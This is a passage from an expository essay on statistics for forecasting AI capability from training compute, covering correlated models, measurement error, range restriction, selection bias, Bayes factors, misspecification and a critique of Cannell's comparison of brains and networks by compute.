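If the hundred models come from ten families of ten and both correlations are about 0.7, then ρx × ρe is about 0.5 and the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The hundred models then count as about 18 independent ones. The standard error of the slope grows by a factor of √5.5, or 2.3, so a slope that appeared to be 3.1 standard errors from zero is only 1.3 away. Raftery tentatively suggests reducing n in the BIC formula when a sample is less efficient than a simple random one. With n at 18, the Bayes factor falls from 11 to about 0.6, so the same data go from positive evidence for a relationship to slight evidence against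 one.

How much a family adds depends on how its members differ. If its models span the whole range of compute, ρx is close to zero and the shared recipe does little harm to the slope estimate. Fine-tuned variants of one base model have almost the same training compute, so ρx is close to 1. If their errors were also identical, the hundred models would count as only ten. Ten models of different sizes therefore give much more information about the slope than ten variants of one model.

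Even a weak correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. Cameron and Miller describe a regression of earnings on characteristics of US states, with 18,946 workers in 49 groups. The correlation between the errors of workers in the same state was only 0.032. But with about 387 workers per state, the design effect was 13.3, so the sample carried as much information about the state characteristics as roughly 1,400 independent workers.

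Uneven group sizes reduce the effective number of models further. Cameron and Miller replace m − 1 with (V/m) + m − 1, where m is now the average group size and V is the variance of the sizes. If one of the ten families had 55 models and the other nine had 5 each, the average would still be ten, but the hundred models would count as about 6 independent ones.

The formula treats every pair of models in a family as equally related and models in different families as unrelated. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, since two developers may train on much of the same text, or one may train on the output of the other's model. Cameron and Miller (2025), in *Spatially Correlated Data*, note that it isn't always clear how to form the groups. An analyst can avoid guessing ρx and ρe by calculating "cluster-robust" standard errors, which are estimated from the pattern of errors in the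 data. But these still require a choice of groups, and with fewer than 20 to 50 groups, depending on the data, the tests can produce too many false positives. Ten families would not be enough for the ordinary version of the method.

### How measurement error hides a relationship

A weak correlation can also understate a strong relationship. Random errors in compute and scores widen the spread of both without making them rise together any more than before, which lowers the correlation. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives Spearman's classic formula for the correction, which rearranges to

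observed r = true r × √(reliability of compute × reliability of scores)

A measurement's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between the things measured. If the true correlation between compute and scores is 0.9 and the reliabilities of the two measurements are 0.8 and 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.4 = 0.57. Compute would appear to account for 32% of the variation in scores, when without errors it would account for 81%. Adding more models measured with the same errors doesn't correct this, as *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* points out.

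Errors in measuring compute shrink the slope in proportion to the reliability of the measurements. With a reliability of 0.8, a true slope of 11.25 points per tenfold increase in compute would appear as 9. Errors in scores add scatter but don't change the slope on average.

A reliability of 0.8 for compute is plausible. The two better grades of compute figures in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* are accurate within a factor of 3 and within a factor of 10. Suppose half the models are in each grade. If those factors are 90% ranges, the errors are normal on a log scale, and the true values have a standard deviation of a factor of 10, the reliability is about 0.8.

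A reliability of 0.5 for scores is harder to justify if the forecaster only wants to predict scores on one particular test. On a test with 198 independent questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points for a model that gets half of them right. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, their reliability is about 0.94, and a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.78. A reliability of 0.5 makes more sense if the forecaster cares about general ability and counts anything specific to the test as error. The "true" correlation then describes general ability, and predictions of scores on that test need not be any better.

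Spearman's formula requires errors that are unrelated to each other and to the true values. If someone estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, the errors in the two will be correlated and may raise the measured correlation instead of lowering it. The formula also requires the reliabilities, which researchers can estimate by measuring the same things twice and correlating the results. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes* does this with yeast data. An evaluator could do something similar by splitting a benchmark in half. The reliability of compute estimates is harder to measure, because two analysts who rely on the same guess about a model's size will make the same mistake.

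If the reliabilities of the two measurements haven't been measured, the corrected correlation depends largely on the values assumed for them. An observed correlation of 0.57 rises to 0.63 if both reliabilities are assumed to be 0.9, and to 0.9 if they are assumed to be 0.8 and 0.5. Assuming 0.6 and 0.5 gives 1.04, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

Correcting a correlation with imprecise reliability estimates can also give misleading results. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. Moss shows that the standard interval for a corrected correlation is too narrow because it treats the reliabilities as exact. In some of his simulations with non-normal data, 95% intervals contained the true correlation only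 52% of the time.

Even a sound correction for measurement error doesn't make the measurements better at predicting, as Schumacker notes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*. The corrected correlation estimates how strong the link would be with perfect data, but a forecaster with imperfect data still has to allow for all of the scatter.

### How a narrow range of compute hides a relationship

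Universities face a similar problem when they check whether an entrance exam predicts grades. They have grades only for the students they admitted, whose exam results are all fairly high, so the exam appears to predict little. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test for the effect of indirect range restriction* traces complaints about this error to the psychologist Cyril Burt, more than half a century ago. A chart of only recent frontier models can mislead in the same way.

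Suppose scores rise by 16 points for each tenfold increase in compute and scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 12 points. If log₁₀ compute has a standard deviation of 1 across the models, the standard deviation of scores is √(16² + 12²) = 20 points and the correlation is 16/20 = 0.8. If we keep only models from a narrower range of compute, so that the standard deviation of log₁₀ compute is 0.25, compute contributes 4 points. The standard deviation of scores is then √(4² + 12²) = 12.6 points, and the correlation falls to 4/12.6 = 0.32. R² falls from 0.64 to 0.10, although the slope and the scatter around the line have not changed.

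Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the formula, due to Thorndike, for working backwards from the narrow sample:

full-range r = k × r / √(1 + r² × (k² − 1))

where k is the standard deviation of log compute in the full range divided by that in the sample. With k = 4 and r = 0.32, it returns 0.8.

The correction assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that the scatter is the same across the full range. If scores flatten out at high compute, or vary more among small models than large ones, the correction can give the wrong answer. It also assumes that models are missing because of their compute and not because of their scores.

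The full range is also hard to choose for AI models. A university can use everyone who applied, but AI models have no equivalent pool. With k = 8 instead of 4, the same sample would give a corrected correlation of 0.94, so an analyst could make the relationship look almost as strong as desired by choosing a wide enough range. Reporting the slope and the scatter in points avoids this problem, because neither depends on the range as long as the straight line holds. Similarly, when a dataset runs from tiny models to the largest, much of a high correlation may come from the width of the range.

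Research on hiring tests suggests that overcorrection is a danger. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of studies on how well these tests predict job performance. It concluded that earlier analyses had systematically overcorrected for restricted range and that the relationships were considerably weaker than researchers had thought.

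### Which models reach the chart

Under the right conditions, formulas can correct a correlation for measurement error or a narrow range. Selection by success is harder to correct for because there is little record of the missing models. Developers have more reason to publish a model that performs well than one that performs poorly, and databases may then favour the models that attract attention. Epoch AI, for example, aims to cover most models that were state of the art at release, have over 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, or have similar historical importance.

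If publication depends on reaching a fixed score, the slope will usually look too shallow. The invented models from earlier gain 16 points per tenfold increase in compute, with normally distributed scatter that has a standard deviation of 12 points. Suppose they average 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers publish only models that score above 50%. At 10²³ FLOP the average model scores 34%, but the few published ones average about 56%. At 10²⁵ FLOP most models pass, and the published ones average 68%, compared with 66% for all of them. A chart of published models would therefore show a gain of about 6 points per tenfold increase instead of 16. Thorndike's formula can't correct this because whether a model is missing depends on its score.

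Developers' choice of which recipes to scale up can bias the slope in the other direction. A developer who tries several recipes on small models has good reason to spend a large training budget on the one that worked best. Suppose recipe A scores 40% and recipe B 50%, both at 10²³ FLOP, and each would gain 9 points from a tenfold increase in compute. The developer trains recipe B with 10²⁵ FLOP and gets 68%. If all three results are published, the best-fitting line rises by 11.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. If only recipe A's small model and recipe B's large one are published, the line rises by 14. Both slopes are higher than 9 because the large model also used the better recipe.

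Regression attributes this advantage to compute because it assumes that the errors average zero at every level of compute, which is false if better recipes get more compute. Cluster-robust standard errors or a larger sample would not remove the bias, and a very large Bayes factor could reflect a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The size of the bias among real models is uncertain, but the dataset comparisons by Heineman and colleagues showed that developers can use small runs to choose what to scale.

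A biased slope may still help predict the capability of the next published model, as long as developers keep choosing and publishing models in the same way. But it is a poor guide to how much a developer would gain by training its current recipe with ten times the compute. To estimate that, the developer would do better to train the recipe at several sizes and include the runs that turned out badly.

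## How Bayesian comparison weighs simplicity, theory and noise

With Raftery's shortcut, an analyst can calculate a Bayes factor without stating what slope to expect. This is convenient, but it skips the step where theory and simplicity enter. In the full calculation, the analyst works out each hypothesis's *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the values its parameters could take:

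P(data | H) = ∫ P(data | w, H) × P(w | H) dw

Here w stands for the parameters, such as the slope, and P(w | H) is their prior under hypothesis H. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes the marginal likelihood as the probability of the observed data, calculated before any data were available. The probabilities of all possible datasets must add up to 1, so a hypothesis that allows for many outcomes can give only a small probability to each.

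MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, splits this quantity into two parts:

marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

The best-fit likelihood is the probability of the data when the parameters have their best-fitting values. The Occam factor is roughly the fraction of the original parameter range that remains plausible given the data. If a hypothesis allows slopes anywhere in a range 2 units wide, and the data narrow that range to 0.2 units, the Occam factor is 0.1.

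MacKay illustrates the penalty with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is that each number adds a fixed whole number to the previous one. Another is a cubic formula with three fractions as coefficients, which can also fit the sequence exactly. If the first number and the step could each be any whole number from −50 to 50, the first theory gives this sequence a probability of (1/101)², or about 1 in 10,000. Each fraction has thousands of possible values, so the cubic gives the sequence a probability of only 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The data therefore favour the first theory by about 40 million to one, although both fit perfectly.

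The penalty for complexity depends on how widely the parameters could range, so counting them can mislead. If theory fixes the size of a bend almost exactly, adding the bend to a line adds little penalty. The comparison can still favor a complex hypothesis with a small Occam factor if the simple one fits the data badly.

The logarithm of the marginal likelihood is also the sum of predictive scores for each observation. The analyst predicts the first observation from the prior alone, and each later one from the prior and the observations before it. Kass and Raftery therefore interpret a Bayes factor as a comparison of predictive success, which makes sense even if neither hypothesis is true. For AI models, many of these predictions concern systems within the range of compute already covered, so a high total is weaker evidence about extrapolation than a back-test on larger models.

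### Four predictions of the same slope

Suppose data from a hundred independent models give a standardised slope of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10. A standardised slope is the number of standard deviations by which scores rise when log compute rises by one standard deviation. With a single predictor, it equals the correlation. The table compares each of four theories with the hypothesis that the slope is zero. Each theory has a normal prior for the slope, written N(mean, standard deviation²).

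If the prior on the slope is N(m, s²), the theory predicts an estimated slope near m with variance s² + 0.1², where s² reflects uncertainty about the true slope and 0.1² reflects sampling error. A flat line predicts an estimate near 0 with variance 0.1². The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two probability densities at the observed estimate, 0.30.

| Prior for the slope | Bayes factor against a zero slope | Slope after seeing the data |
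|---|---|---|
| N(0.3, 0.1²) | 64 | 0.30 ± 0.07 |
| N(0, 1²) | 8.6 | 0.30 ± 0.10 |
| N(0, 10²) | 0.9 | 0.30 ± 0.10 |
| N(0.8, 0.1²) | 0.12 | 0.55 ± 0.07 |

The largest possible Bayes factor here is 90, for a theory that predicts a slope of exactly 0.30. The first theory's Bayes factor is close to that because most of its prior probability is near the observed value. The second theory's is similar to the 11 from Raftery's shortcut because its prior, N(0, 1²), contains about as much information as one of the hundred observations. The fourth theory correctly predicts a positive slope, but its prior is concentrated around the wrong value, so the data are eight times as probable under a flat line as under this theory.

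The third prior puts 92% of its probability on impossible slopes, because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The second and third priors lead to the same estimate of the slope, but their Bayes factors differ almost tenfold. A wide enough prior will make the Bayes factor favour zero even when the estimate is far from it, an observation Kass and Raftery attribute to Bartlett. An analyst who chooses a very wide prior to be neutral therefore ends up favouring the flat line. Kass and Raftery recommend checking how much the result depends on the prior, for example by halving and doubling its width. Doing this for N(0, 1²) gives Bayes factors of 15 and 4.4, so the evidence for a slope is positive in each case but its strength is uncertain.

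### Credit for predicting in advance

The first theory's Bayes factor of 64 is valid only if the data didn't influence the theory's prior. An analyst who sees an estimate of 0.30 and then chooses the prior N(0.3, 0.1²) will also calculate 64, but would have chosen N(0.8, 0.1²) after an estimate of 0.8. If the true slope were zero, an analyst who always centred the prior on the estimate would get a Bayes factor above 1 in about 40% of samples, compared with about 8% for an analyst who fixed the prior at N(0.3, 0.1²) beforehand.

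A fair calculation averages over all the priors the analyst might have adopted. If the centres of those priors would have followed N(0, 1²), averaging lowers the Bayes factor from 64 to 8.5, about the same as for the vague theory.

Checking a theory against already known results, or *postdiction*, can still provide evidence. If someone derives a slope from other experiments without using the benchmark scores, the prediction counts even if the scores came out first. It is hard to show that the scores didn't influence the choice of theory, though, because the people choosing have often seen them.

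Existing theories of scaling don't supply a prior as sharp as N(0.3, 0.1²). The theories of Sharma and Kaplan and of Michaud and colleagues describe the loss of models trained with a single recipe, and the standardised slope across developers also depends on the range of compute in the sample. A forecaster could defend predicting a positive slope. Using only the positive half of N(0, 1²) as the prior gives a Bayes factor of about 17, twice that from the full distribution.

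### Simplicity as a prior

The Occam factor can favor a simpler theory without a prior belief that the world is simple. MacKay gives the two theories of the number sequence equal prior probabilities, and the preference for the simpler one comes from the data. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff put the preference in the prior instead. He proposed giving a hypothesis a weight of roughly 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces its predictions. More generally, MacKay explains that any code for sending hypotheses as messages implies a prior, in which a message of L bits has probability 2^(−L).

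A prior of this kind can be very strong. If it takes 10 more bits to describe a bent line than a straight one, the odds are 1,024 to 1 against the bend before any data arrive. But the number of bits depends on the language used for the description. Changing the language alters L by at most a fixed amount, which matters little with unlimited data but can matter more than the data when there are only a hundred noisy scores.

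A short description can also make a vague prediction. "Scores rise with compute" is very short, but it incurs an Occam penalty because it doesn't specify the slope. "Scores rise 9 points per tenfold increase up to 10²⁶ FLOP and 4 points after that" is longer but makes a much more specific prediction.

A simplicity prior can justify starting with the log-linear model and asking for evidence before making it more complex. But a forecaster shouldn't present that preference as support from benchmark scores, because it would be just as strong without them. The Occam factor does reflect the data, but its size also depends on the parameter priors, so the forecaster should report them.

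### The rivals that matter

A flat line is the wrong alternative to test the log-linear model against, because the dispute is over what the model needs besides a nonzero slope. Controlled runs already show that more compute reduces loss and tends to improve broad averages of test scores, so a Bayes factor of 64 against a zero slope mostly confirms what both sides accept.

| Addition to the straight line | Change to the formula | Where forecasts would differ |
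|---|---|---|
| Release date | Add c × date | A developer uses more compute without newer methods |
| Recipe-specific intercepts | Replace a with a separate aⱼ for each recipe | The next model comes from an unusually efficient or inefficient developer |
| Bend | Add d × (log₁₀ C)² | Compute goes beyond the range of the data |
| Ceiling | Let scores level off below 100% | Scores approach the ceiling |

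Noisy data may barely distinguish these hypotheses. In the earlier invented example, the scores of a hundred models rise by 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a scatter of 12 points. Suppose the best-fitting bend makes the slope fall by 2 points with each tenfold step, from 9 at 10²⁴ FLOP to 1 at 10²⁸, so that d = −1 in the formula. If compute is normally distributed on the log scale, the standard error of d is 0.85, so d is only 1.2 standard errors from zero.

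With N(0, 2²) as the prior for d, the Bayes factor is 1.4 in favour of the straight line, so an analyst who began with even odds would end up giving it a 59% probability. Even a theory that predicted this exact bend would get a Bayes factor of only 2 over the straight line. Yet at 10²⁸ FLOP the straight line gives an expected score of 86%, while the best-fitting bent line gives 71%.

With a scatter of 12 points, a fit would need about 650 independent models to put the same bend three standard errors from zero. With a scatter of 4 points, it would need about 72. This is one reason controlled runs can give more evidence about the shape of a curve than a larger collection of public scores.

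Release date is hard to separate from compute because both have increased together. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.9, and scores depend only on compute, with which they have a correlation of 0.6. Scores will then have a correlation of 0.54 with date. In a hundred independent models with these correlations, the Bayes factor for compute alone over date alone would be about 160. If the models are so closely related that they count as only 18 independent ones, the Bayes factor falls to about 2.5. Including both variables raises the standard error of the compute slope from 1.2 to 2.8 points, even if all hundred models are independent.

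Kass and Raftery give a real example in which the choice of curve was uncertain but greatly affected the conclusion. They used records of 441 Irish students to compare the odds of completing second-level education at academic and vocational schools. The data favoured a lopsided S-curve over the ordinary logit curve by a Bayes factor of 3.7, which is weak evidence. For students of high ability and high social class, the odds were 23 times as high at academic schools under the logit curve and 91 times as high under the lopsided one.

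They recommend *model averaging*, which weights each hypothesis's predictions by its posterior probability. For the Irish students, the averaged 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 13 to 314, compared with 10 to 52 under the logit curve alone. In the invented AI example, averaging the straight and bent lines gives an expected score of about 81% at 10²⁸ FLOP. The forecast's standard deviation rises from 13 points under the straight line alone to 16, because it now includes uncertainty about the line's shape.

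### Borrowing a slope from controlled runs

Most model families are too small to give a precise slope of their own. A *hierarchical model* shares information between them by treating each family's intercept and slope as draws from a wider population:

score = aⱼ + bⱼ × (log₁₀(C) − 24) + error

aⱼ ~ N(a, τₐ²) and bⱼ ~ N(b, τ_b²)

Here j labels the family, and the two τ's measure how much families differ. If both are zero, all families share one line, as in the plain log-linear model. If both are very large, each family's estimate depends almost entirely on its own data. Values in between produce *partial pooling*, which pulls imprecise estimates towards the average.

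For example, suppose families have an average slope of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard deviation of 2. The estimated slope from one small family's data is 15, with a standard error of 4. The weights are proportional to 1/2² for the population average and 1/4² for the family's estimate, so the family's estimate gets a weight of 20% and the combined estimate is 10.2. If the family's standard error were 1, its estimate would get a weight of 80% and the combined estimate would be 13.8.

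Controlled runs can supply the prior for the slope. Kass and Raftery describe a similar use of related evidence in biology. Experimenters had predicted that two cell lines in one strain of *E. coli* would have equal rates of a certain mutation. A significance test could fail to reject equality but couldn't measure the evidence for it. Kass and Raftery used 12 other strains to estimate how large a difference to expect if the prediction was wrong. The Bayes factor was about 15 in favour of no difference.

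This approach assumes the strains are *exchangeable*, meaning nobody had a reason beforehand to expect this strain to differ from the others in a particular direction. That assumption is doubtful for AI models, because many controlled runs involve small models, and developers of the largest systems may use recipes that respond differently to scale. The runs must also measure the same capability score, since the slope for loss doesn't give the slope for test accuracy.

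Even a precise slope estimate from one recipe leaves uncertainty about the slope for another. If controlled runs give a slope of 9 points with a standard error of 0.5, and slopes vary between recipes with a standard deviation of 2, the uncertainty in a new recipe's slope is √(0.5² + 2²), or about 2.1 points. Running more sizes of the same recipe would barely reduce this. Running several different recipes would give a better estimate of the average slope and of how much recipes vary.

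A hierarchical model also gives different prediction intervals for new and familiar developers. Suppose the 12-point scatter at 10²⁴ FLOP combines differences between recipes, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and other variation, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. The 95% interval for a new developer's model is about 24 points on either side of the line. If the analyst knows a developer's intercept well, the interval is only about 13 points on either side of that developer's own line. But if each developer has contributed only one model, the scores contain almost no information about how to divide the scatter, so the division depends on the prior.

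### When every candidate is wrong

Posterior probabilities add up to 100% over the hypotheses the analyst has listed, whether or not any of them is true. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that in social science all the models in use are false, so analysts need to know what happens when they compare wrong ones. As the number of observations n grows, the posterior for each hypothesis behaves roughly as

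posterior ∝ prior × exp(−n × (d − d*))

where d is now the average amount of log probability per observation that the hypothesis loses relative to the true process, and d* is the smallest such loss among the candidates. The posterior therefore concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth by this measure. The closest one may still be a poor approximation, and Gelman and Shalizi note that it need not even give the best predictions.

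A coin example from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) shows how Bayesian comparison can strongly favour one of two equally wrong hypotheses. The only hypotheses considered are that the coin lands heads 20% or 80% of the time, but the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 100 tosses, there is a 76% chance that the counts of heads and tails differ by at least 4, which gives one hypothesis a posterior probability above 99%. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) describes similar behaviour in biology, where comparisons of nearly equally wrong models give some evolutionary trees far too much support.

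The true explanation may also be missing from the explanations being compared. Kass and Raftery describe a comparison of three accounts of high ozone readings in Houston between 1974 and 1986: no change in how often they occurred, a gradual decrease and an abrupt decrease. The Bayes factor for an abrupt decrease was 135 over a gradual one but only 2.75 over no change. Later analysis suggested that new measuring instruments could have produced the apparent drop. A change in how evaluators run a benchmark could similarly look like a bend in the capability curve.

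Credible intervals can fail for the same reason. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that when the statistical model is wrong, these intervals may contain the true value at a rate arbitrarily far from the stated one. More data may not fix this. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a wrong description of how the data arose is more troublesome than a wrong prior, whose influence shrinks as the sample grows. When the data come from many AI models, the description is wrong if it treats related models as independent.

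To look for such problems, Gelman and Shalizi recommend *posterior predictive checks*. The analyst simulates many datasets from the fitted model and calculates the same statistic for each one and for the real data. If the real value is very unusual among the simulated ones, the model has missed something. For example, Mertens and colleagues found slopes of 1.10 and 0.47 in the lower and upper halves of their compute range. To check whether a single S-curve could plausibly produce that difference, an analyst could repeatedly simulate 122 scores from the curve, preserving the relationships between models from the same developer, and count how often the two slopes differ by at least 0.63.

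This kind of check can reveal a fault before anyone has a better model. In their study of American voting, Gelman and Shalizi describe a model that gave each state its own intercept but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that the model didn't fit, so the researchers let the effect of income vary by state too, without ever calculating the probability that either model was true. They found that the gap between how rich and poor people voted was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

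Passing a check is informative only if a model with the fault in question would probably have failed it. For instance, comparing the simulated and real average scores would be nearly useless, because the analyst fitted the model to match the real average. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge a debate over whether posterior predictive checks have enough power to find faults.

Gelman and Shalizi also disagree with Kass and Raftery about how to handle competing models. They prefer to build a larger model that contains the candidates as special cases rather than average over them, partly because posterior probabilities are so sensitive to arbitrary features of the priors. The bent line already contains the straight one, at d = 0, so an analyst could report the range for d instead. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 0.7. If the rest of the fit stays the same, varying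 d across this range moves the expected score at 10²⁸ FLOP from 46% to 96%. Model averaging produced a narrower forecast because it gave substantial weight to d being exactly zero. That weight is hard to justify here, because a power law in loss implies some bend in scores.

### Which scaling claims could fail

A claim can gain support from evidence only if it rules something out. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) apply this standard to two versions of the idea that more compute produces more capable AI. The weak version is that loss on new data falls as a power law in training compute. Finding that loss stops falling as compute increases would falsify it. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider it uninteresting by itself, because people care about loss mainly for its supposed connection to what models can do.

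The strong version is that new cognitive abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as loss falls. It doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when, so Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that no result could contradict it. If a larger model gains no new ability, a supporter can say that an even larger one will. In Bayesian terms, the strong version spreads its probability over so many outcomes that observing any one of them gives it little support.

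Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also question how researchers identify new abilities. Earlier work found that some sudden jumps in arithmetic performance disappeared when evaluators measured how close an answer was instead of counting only exact answers. People who score well on one task also tend to score well on others, which is part of the case for treating an IQ score as a measure of general ability. If language models don't show the same pattern, their IQ scores may not measure anything comparable. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore ask researchers to predict exact abilities in advance, use varied metrics and preregister their hypotheses and analyses.

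Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's argument against the strong version depends on defining it to include unpredictability. A forecaster who says that models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP will pass a particular test is making a different claim, which could turn out to be false. The weak version allows a wide range of outcomes. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite exponents from 0.07 to 0.35 across tasks, so a tenfold increase in compute could remove anywhere from 15% to 55% of the loss that follows the power law.

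The log-linear model for test scores lies between the two versions. It concerns abilities that people care about, but a forecaster can protect it from almost any result by blaming low scores on inefficient recipes. The forecaster can make it falsifiable by fixing the slope, the scatter and the rules for including models before the results arrive. Even then, a single result may be weak evidence. In the invented example, the line predicts 59% at 10²⁵ FLOP, but one model could score 36% and still fall within the 95% prediction interval. But if 20 independent new models averaged 50% at that compute, their average would be nearly three standard errors below the prediction, even after allowing for uncertainty in the line.

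## Brains and neural networks ranked by training compute

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, made a Bayesian case for forecasting from training compute that covered brains as well as artificial networks. He argued that the best way to predict the future is to find a simple model that fits the past. His own model is

performance ≈ P = C × T

where C is the number of operations a network performs in each cycle and T is the number of cycles it trains for. For an artificial network, P is its training compute. For a brain, it is roughly the number of operations the brain performs while the animal grows up.

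The formula describes only the best systems, which have efficient designs and learning methods. It also assumes that a network's capacity N is roughly proportional to the data D it learns from, both measured in bits. Cannell put the human brain's P at about 10²⁵ operations and expected AI to reach that level between 2026 and 2032. He gave a 75% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person, would arrive by 2032.

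### The data behind the claim

Cannell used 17 examples. Six are the whole brains of a roundworm, honey bee, lizard, cat, raven and human. Two are parts of brains, the owl monkey's visual cortex and the human language areas. The other nine are artificial networks, from a 2010 classifier of handwritten digits to the language models GPT-3 and Chinchilla. He considered his estimates of P for the brains accurate to roughly a factor of ten.

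Cannell asked readers to imagine a committee of experts ranking a long list of brains and networks by intelligence. No such committee met, and his table describes each system in a few words instead of ranking it. He wrote that P explains much more of the variation in intelligence than any other simple candidate he knew of, and that it fits the past well for such a simple model. But he didn't calculate a correlation or a Bayes factor, and nobody could calculate either from his table because it has no scores.

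When a reader asked about apparent exceptions, Cannell replied that the model predicts only a correlation. He argued that even a weak correlation would give the model an enormous posterior probability because it is so simple and the dataset so large. A correlation of 0.3 across 1,000 independent systems would leave little doubt that a relationship exists. With only 17 systems, the same correlation gives a Bayes factor of about 0.5 by Raftery's approximation, which slightly favours no relationship.

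Cannell thought someone could easily assemble the large dataset, and he expected hundreds or thousands more examples of successful brains and networks to show the same pattern. He hadn't collected those data, and limiting the prediction to successful examples makes it more likely to hold, because it excludes networks that used a lot of compute and performed badly. His table does include Ethereum mining, which used compute without any learning. He estimated that miners used the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁸ operations to secure the cryptocurrency, thousands of times the human brain's P.

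### What the six whole brains show

The whole brains provide the clearest test because most people would agree on their order, which Cannell called obvious and probably uncontroversial. The table lists them in that order, from least to most intelligent, with his estimates. The time is how long the animal takes to mature, except that for humans he counts up to about age 30.

| Brain | Synapses | Time (seconds) | P (operations) | N (bits) | D (bits) |
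|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10⁵ | 10⁸ |
| Honey bee | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| Lizard | 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ |
| Cat | 1.2 × 10¹² | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10²¹ | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Raven | 2 × 10¹² | 10⁸ | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ |
| Human | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁹ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ |

P puts the six brains in exactly this order. There are 6! = 720 possible orders, so a random one would match with probability 1 in 720. A theory that predicted this order with certainty would have a Bayes factor of 720 over random ordering. If the judges instead put the bee above the lizard, P's order would differ from theirs by one swap of adjacent brains. A random order would be at least that close 1 time in 120.

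But N and time each give the same order too, and so does D, apart from a tie between the lizard and the cat. The tie comes from rounding, since Cannell's figures for the cat (10⁶ bits per second for 2 × 10⁷ seconds) multiply to 2 × 10¹³. If each theory ranks intelligence strictly by its own variable, all of them predict the observed ranking equally well, and the Bayes factor between any two is 1. The six brains are therefore evidence that larger brains that develop for longer tend to be more intelligent, but not that P matters more than size, data or time.

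P and N agree so closely partly because Cannell builds both from the number of synapses. For most of the brains, he assumes that each synapse performs 100 operations per second:

P ≈ synapses × 100 × time in seconds

He gets N by allowing about 5 bits per synapse. After his rounding, every row of the table satisfies P = 10 × N × time. Across the six brains, N varies by a factor of 10¹⁰ and time by only 10⁴, so most of the variation in P comes from N. The correlation between log P and log N is 0.996.

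Cannell also considered the match between N and D striking. The match is loose, since N ranges from a thousandth of D to equal to D across the six brains. A closer match would make P harder to test, because a ranking can't show which of size, data and compute matters if all three always rise together. A ranking also can't show how intelligence rises with P, because the brains would appear in the same order whether intelligence rose in proportion to P, in proportion to its logarithm, or in a few large jumps.

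Errors in P could also change the order. Most of the tenfold gap between the cat and the raven comes from the time they take to mature, which is about eight months for the cat and three years for the raven. If each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value, and the errors are independent, there is about a 12% chance that the cat's true P is higher than the raven's.

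### Elephants and pilot whales

Very large brains are a harder test, and Cannell discusses two. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but most are in the cerebellum, where each neuron has few synapses. The elephant's cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as the human one, so Cannell thinks it unlikely that elephants have more synapses overall.

The long-finned pilot whale is harder to explain. It has about 3.7 × 10¹⁰ neurons in its cortex, compared with 1.5 × 10¹⁰ in humans, and Cannell accepts that it may have more synapses. He points out that it matures about 50% faster, which could mean that it takes two-thirds as long or half as long. If each of its neurons has as many synapses as a human one, the whale's P is about 1.6 times ours in the first case and still 1.2 times ours in the second.

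Cannell suggests that whales learn less because the open ocean gives them few chances to use tools. He also argues that language gave humans access to the compressed experience of their ancestors, which turned a modest advantage in brainpower into culture and technology. These explanations are plausible, but they add causes that aren't in the formula. They also complicate the forecast, because AI models train on human writing and so might get much of the benefit of culture with less compute than a brain uses.

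### Comparing artificial networks with brains

Artificial networks could help separate P from N, because a developer can train a small network for a long time or a large one briefly. Chinchilla outperformed GPT-3 with about twice the compute and fewer than half the parameters, which favours P over N. But Chinchilla was also trained on more data, so this comparison can't separate P from D.

The table offers few other useful comparisons. Cannell concedes that most of the networks are specialists whose performance can't be meaningfully compared. AlphaGo, for instance, plays Go, while Deep Speech 2 transcribes speech. Three of the networks classify images, and P ranks them in the expected order: the digit classifier, then AlexNet, then CLIP. A random ordering would do the same 1 time in 6.

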